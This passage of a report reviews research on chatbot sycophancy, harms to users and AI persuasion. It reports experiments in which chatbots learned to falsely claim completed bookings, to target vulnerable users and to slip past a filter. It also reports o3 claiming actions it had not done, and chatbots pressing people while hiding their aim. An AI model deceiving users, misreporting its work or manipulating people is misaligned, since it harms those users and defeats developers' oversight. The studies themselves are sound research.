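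Other promises led to visible changes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, for an update released in October 2025. By November users could choose among several ChatGPT personalities, as OpenAI had promised in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had also promised to announce even subtle changes in behaviour. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that release notes in March 2026 listed a reduction in "teaser-style phrasing", such as telling users they would never believe what came next.

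Some of the remaining promises are harder to check. OpenAI said it would block a release over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good, but outsiders would not normally hear about a model the company held back. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which outsiders could confirm only if they knew the weightings used.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

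### Manipulating simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers used small models of the time, mainly Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

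They set up four situations:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool always failed, and they could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
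- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions through their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The original model had already received safety training and behaved well in most of these situations, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers also found such behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

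In the first version of the therapy experiment, every user rewarded harmful encouragement. In a later version, only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not explicitly call the users gullible. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour, and the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

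Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy experiment. The model's scores on standard tests did improve, so a developer who trusted those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead more subtly steered users away from booking at all. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter caught the false claims but missed the discouragement, so training continued to reward it.

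These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users do so. The researchers called the advice setup unrealistic but argued that the results still matter if even a small minority of people give such feedback. It is plausible that some do, since someone who wants support for a bad decision may well press thumbs-up when they get it.

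### Do newer training methods avoid the problem?

Developers can replace some human ratings with an AI judge, which scores replies against written criteria, but those criteria can still reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta by asking Anthropic's Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

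The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model on these criteria and others on criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. The first group agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of tests, and the second in 36.9%. The gap is modest, and the team had chosen values likely to produce it. Values chosen at random had mixed effects. Still, a developer who asks for a supportive chatbot could get a slightly more sycophantic one without realising that the criteria caused it.

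Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three collections of human ratings and found a weaker preference for flattery than the usual explanation suggests. People favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often the user deserved the agreement. When users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while paid raters in a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings probably resemble the Chatbot Arena votes more closely, since they also come from people judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues show that training can amplify even a weak preference.

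Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with the user. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse, so the model keeps as much as possible of what it would otherwise have learned. The penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage of training.

For some tasks, developers can avoid relying on approval. They can run a program to see whether it works, or have software check a mathematical proof, and reward the model only for success. No such check exists for advice on whether to leave a spouse. Automatic scoring can also reward deception if the check is imperfect. OpenAI found that its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, much like the booking chatbot. When training GPT-5, the company set impossible tasks and rewarded the model for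 admitting that it couldn't complete them. In tests with broken browsing tools, the share of deceptive replies fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model.

Sycophancy can also increase after training ends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message, much as a chatbot's memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Better training therefore seems able to greatly reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

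### Habit and intention

The booking chatbot's words alone don't show whether it intended to deceive its users. A model intends to manipulate someone if it has some representation of what that person believes and chooses its words to change that belief. A model with only a manipulative habit could produce the same words without that aim, because similar replies scored well in training.

Learned habits, without any plan, could explain the chatbot behaviour that looks purposeful in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, especially the targeting of vulnerable users. Encouraging harm scored well after certain background descriptions and badly after others, so training strengthened it only after the descriptions where it scored well. When the filter removed lies about bookings, the next most successful kind of reply replaced them.

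The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often justified deceiving people, supposedly for their own benefit. It rarely included a harmful motive. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. They suspect that training distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned a high score.

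This matters for any rule that defines manipulation by intent, as many philosophers do. A regulator would probably fail to prove that ChatGPT meant to manipulate the user who claimed to be a prophet, because nobody can reliably establish what a model intends. Looking for the developer's intent might not help either. OpenAI did not set out to build a model that flatters users, and its Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

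A rule could instead be based on the chatbot's effect, or on what its developer knew and failed to prevent. Before the April update, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and some testers had sensed that something was wrong. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". An investigator can check a company's reward weights, test results and internal warnings for evidence that it foresaw harm, without having to settle whether a chatbot can intend anything.

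## What does a flattering chatbot do to the people who rely on it?

Training a chatbot on user approval can make it flatter people, but the flattery does harm mainly if it changes what they believe, feel or do. Researchers have looked for such changes in experiments, real conversations and psychiatric records. The experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect, but the effects they found are much milder than the delusions and crises in the psychiatric records.

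### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. They measured how often each model explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do. This measure covers more than agreement with factual mistakes. For example, a chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you" to a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" flatters the user while contradicting them.

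The main finding was that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, a gap of 48 points.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who behaved badly. They chose only posts where the vote had gone against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47% of these.

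That last figure leaves out replies that took no side. A typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of all its replies, which is still a lot of support for bad behaviour.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the use of highly rated online comments as the human baseline in a letter to the journal *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026). Meng argued that these comments may not reflect how people respond to one another in real life, where humans flatter too. A friend who hears about a quarrel in person will probably be kinder than commenters on Reddit.

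In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many people expect a chatbot to be impartial, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They left open whether friends would have agreed with the user more or less often. Meng's objection therefore weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but it does not affect the researchers' experiments on users, which compared one AI reply with another.

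### What flattery does to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The disputes were adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong by other users. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The flattering chatbot in this experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

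Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the flattered participants' average ratings differed from those of participants who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
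| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. The live chats better reflect ordinary use, so the 10% drop in willingness to repair is more informative than the 28% drop.

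Participants still preferred the chatbot that flattered them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to consult it again. A warm tone made no difference to how they judged the dispute, so making a chatbot sound more machine-like probably wouldn't help.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery influenced them just as much. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

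These ratings measure what people said they would do, and someone who tells a researcher that they won't apologise may still apologise later. Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to write to the other person in the dispute, which is closer to real behaviour. After criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattery. This was an exploratory analysis, and writing such a message in an experiment is easier than sending one.

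A bigger difficulty is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The researchers explain that they didn't include one because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Criticism may have made some people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been, in which case flattery caused only part of the difference.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. The experiment had 1,099 participants. After one conversation about a conflict, those who used the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so these results don't contradict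 theirs. But they suggest that replacing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one may achieve less than the table implies.

### Three weeks of flattery

Cheng and colleagues examined only brief interactions, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* pointed out. People who confide in a chatbot for weeks might learn to discount its praise, or might come to depend on it.

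Ibrahim and colleagues, including two researchers from the earlier study, tested this with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

Participants felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By one measure, people who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average. Among those who used the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

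They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives too, rating their interactions with other people at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers think the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to talk about the problem further.

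However, the flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They were no less humble about their own opinions and did not rate themselves more favourably than the average person. The fall in satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it needs repeating. Myra Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026), but a fall of 0.19 points in satisfaction over three weeks falls well short of that.

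### What happens in real conversations

Experimenters can't ethically encourage people's delusions to see what happens, so evidence about the worst cases has to come from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used AI models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages. The system also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, the kind that content rules are mainly meant to catch.

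The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential. By this they mean a risk that a conversation will lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really theirs, or act against their own values. They divided it into three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude might confirm a user's false beliefs. In some conversations it used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.
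- **Value judgement distortion:** A user hands moral questions over to Claude. For example, some users repeatedly asked for verdicts on their partners, and Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users themselves considered acceptable.
- **Action distortion:** A user lets Claude make personal decisions. Some asked what to write to a romantic interest and received complete messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

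Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Severe reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. It usually happened through flattery, and Claude rarely invented the false belief.

At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would produce 100,000 severe cases daily, the most to expect of any one kind. The measured rate for reality distortion gives about 76,000. These estimates assume that people use other chatbots as they use Claude and that those chatbots respond similarly, but the researchers expect rates to vary considerably between companies.

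The risk also depends on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm. The figure was less than 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A chatbot used mostly for writing code could therefore have a low overall rate even if it often gave poor advice about marriages.

Many people who receive a ready-made message will edit it, or send it and be glad they did. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude later told it "it wasn't me". At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about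 48,000 and 18,000 cases daily.

The researchers regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. But the classifier could also have overcounted. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study is therefore better evidence that such harm occurs than of how often it occurs.

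In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings fell below average only when conversations showed signs, often including regret, that users had acted or made judgements against their own values. A developer who relies on ratings will therefore miss harm that users don't notice.

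The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before that, but the increase took place over several months, which suggests that the new models were not the whole explanation.

People may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or better models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about errors and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, which also occurred within those topics. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause.

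### Emotional dependence

People can form attachments to general-purpose chatbots as well as to companion apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, about a third of whom had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support during the previous year. Most of that group had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

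The best-known trial of these effects is a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

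On average, participants ended the trial very slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether it or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change. The differences between the assigned groups were also small. For example, people who used voice mode were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4.

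The result that attracted most concern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then turned to ChatGPT, which would produce the same pattern.

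*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship on Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. It has a similar limitation, because the people who rely most on a companion may already have been withdrawing from others.

Kirk and colleagues assigned participants to different versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to separate the chatbot's effects from the traits of people who seek it out. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that its manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

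After the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions about 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warmer versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment. The researchers compare the pattern to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less.

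Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health. The trial is good evidence that a developer can design a chatbot to increase attachment, but weaker evidence of serious harm, since feeling somewhat sad when a conversation ends is not a clinical problem.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, which found even less cause for concern. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the trial was small, and an average can hide a few people who become badly dependent.

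OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users around that time, so this would be 1.2 million people.

### Delusions and crises

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

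Such estimates are very sensitive to errors. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition and a test wrongly flags 1% of people who don't have it. Among a million people, the test would find at most 100 true cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI does not give its false alarm rate, but it acknowledges the problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis, because some people in any population this large will be psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. The important question is whether the chatbot makes them better or worse.

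In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched clinicians' notes in the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis.

In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, the AI itself had become the subject of a delusion. Only three patients had apparently been healthy before the chatbot set off their symptoms. But 17 were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people may be especially vulnerable early in an illness, before they or their families have recognised it.

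All but four of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this model was known for sycophancy, but they do not claim that it caused the cases. Chatbots were also becoming more popular. The true number of patients could be much higher, because the search could find only those whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes.

*New research*, from Aarhus University in Denmark, reports similar findings. Researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them. Worsened delusions were the most common harm, but there were also possible cases of worsened mania, suicidal thinking and eating disorders.

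A chatbot's contribution is hard to isolate in individual cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot appeared to have reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. But as the title indicates, the psychiatrists attributed the episode to drugs. The chatbot may have made the illness worse or harder to treat without starting it.

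Psychosis can also lead people to use chatbots more. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may spend all night asking ChatGPT about it, since it doesn't get tired or change the subject. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how such delusions might develop, cites research showing that conversations tend to continue when chatbots endorse users' delusions. This could mean that endorsement keeps people talking, or that the most deluded users talk longer and draw more endorsement.

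Research on the subject is still thin. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found 119 articles, 36 of them on dependence and only seven on psychosis. They caution that press reports and untested allegations in lawsuits do not establish cause or represent users in general. Another review, *The Parallel Consultation*, adds that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. For now, it seems likely that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, but it is much less certain that they often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

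### Can people choose an agreeable adviser?

Someone could accept this evidence and still argue that adults are entitled to an adviser who agrees with them. People choose friends who take their side, and a person in distress may need comfort before criticism. Meng warns in a letter to Science that making chatbots less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic and harder to use.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots in random order, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to keep using. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Many who chose the flattering chatbot therefore seem to have wanted understanding more than an impartial opinion, which is reasonable.

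The argument is weaker when users mistake flattery for impartiality, because someone who asks for a second opinion doesn't get one from a model that repeats their own. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their views.

First impressions are also a poor guide to what people will want later. In the British trial, for example, the appeal of the warmer chatbots faded. A choice also means less if the product makes it hard to leave, as some companion apps do.

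Choosing a flattering chatbot can affect people other than the user, even when the user's choice is fully informed. When flattery makes a user less willing to apologise, it also harms the other person in the dispute, who had no say in which chatbot the user consulted.

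## How far can chatbots change beliefs and actions by persuasion that the rules allow?

Chatbots can influence people by arguing with them as well as by flattering them, and content rules allow much of this kind of argument. Even under OpenAI's ban on campaigning, a user can ask ChatGPT for the best case against a higher minimum wage. Researchers have told chatbots to change people's minds and measured how far they succeed.

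### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model for about nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the average was 15.2 points.

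Other participants only read a 200-word message that a model had written. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading the message, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is probably the better guide, since the advantage appeared with two models in separate experiments.

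The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Instructing them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Telling the model about the participant's views and background added less than half a point on average. The number of factual claims mattered much more in these experiments than targeting each person's psychological weak spots, which is how many people fear chatbots will persuade. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

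Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the most persuasive methods tended to lower that figure. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects that a model pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of real ones and starts inventing them.

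The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims, however. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A provider that stopped its chatbot from saying anything false might therefore remove little of its power to persuade people about ordinary political questions.

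A persuader might not need a leading company's product either. The researchers had a small open-weight Llama model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. No provider can ban the account of someone who runs such a model on their own computer.

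People may be harder to persuade about famous politicians than about a policy they have rarely thought about. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion about candidates before three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale of preference between the two, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

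The size of these effects depends partly on the comparison. Canadians whose chatbot promoted Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot promoted his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Part of that gap exists because the pro-Poilievre chatbot drew people away from Carney. The pro-Carney chatbot raised intended votes for him by 5.0 points compared with what participants had said before the conversation. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised intended votes for Poilievre by 7.2 points in normal conversations, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. In the United States, the before-and-after changes were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

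Most of the chatbots' claims in these experiments were also accurate, but chatbots promoting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay factual.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chatbots look very powerful next to Vargiu and Nai's estimate that political advertising usually shifts less than one percentage point of the vote, but that estimate comes from other studies with other participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by randomly assigning some people to a chatbot and others to a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. It tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 participants in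 two experiments in August and November 2025.

The chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a one-minute video. They raised support for a $15 federal minimum wage by 14 points. A technical fault replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier experiment to estimate its effect at 6 points. In both cases the chatbots had more time to make their argument. A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a minute.

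Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. The researchers also told the models to use facts and evidence, an instruction that had worked very well in the British experiments, but this time it made no overall difference. The table shows how many percentage points each model in the November experiment added to the share of people who took its side.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
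|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates have wide margins of error, but the drop for GPT-5 is large, and GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in August. To look for an explanation, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations. When GPT-5 had no instruction about facts, it was unusually likely to suggest an action, such as signing a petition or calling a state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with such suggestions, but not in those with more named sources and numbers. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since a chatbot may wait until someone seems convinced before it suggests a petition.

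These results conflict with the earlier ones, probably because the best way to persuade varies from model to model. A chatbot that cites many statistics may therefore not always be the most persuasive, and developers may not be able to solve the problem by limiting the number of claims.

The models almost never refused to persuade, so refusals offered almost no protection. In the August experiment, every model carried out the persuasion task in every conversation. In November, the only exception was a conversation in which Claude declined to argue for one side and discussed both.

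### From opinions to actions

People can report a changed opinion without acting on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to sign real petitions. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and assigned each a cause, such as protecting trees, ending child poverty or reforming the voting system. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign and was instructed not to reveal this aim. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

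The chatbots increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second. They had less influence on actions that took more time or money. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation only about 8 pence more from their bonus payment. They could also raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and the chatbot added an average of 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition.

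The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment or across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation. More tellingly, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points.

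The other strategies relied less on evidence about the issue. In one, the chatbot had people plan exactly when and how they would act. In another, it led them from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge, so that refusing to sign would seem inconsistent. In a third, it asked them to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Charities and canvassers have long used such methods, and no content rule clearly forbids them. But they are closer to pressure than a list of facts is, especially when the chatbot hides its purpose.

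Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where each candidate's chatbot made that candidate's own supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote but had no significant effect on the other side's supporters. The pattern was much less consistent in Canada and Poland.

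A chatbot could therefore help one side in an election without changing anybody's mind. Any harm to the people it mobilises is harder to identify. Someone who wants more trees and signs a petition for them has acted on their own views, and may be glad of the push. The stronger objection is that it's unfair to everybody else if only one side can afford to mobilise its supporters this way.

### Getting people to listen

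All of these experiments paid people to take part, and most participants who began a conversation kept talking, but a campaign has to win people's attention first. One referee of the work by Lin and colleagues noted that people who agree to chat with an AI may also be more open to its arguments than other voters. The published reviews, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, also include the complaint that nobody had checked whether participants voted as they said they would.

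In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to include the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. The chatbot figures assume that one conversation in twenty produces a lasting change of view. Each conversation cost $3.68 when the researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, or about $74 per persuaded voter (20 × $3.68). Each cost $2.39 when they recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, or about $48 per persuaded voter.

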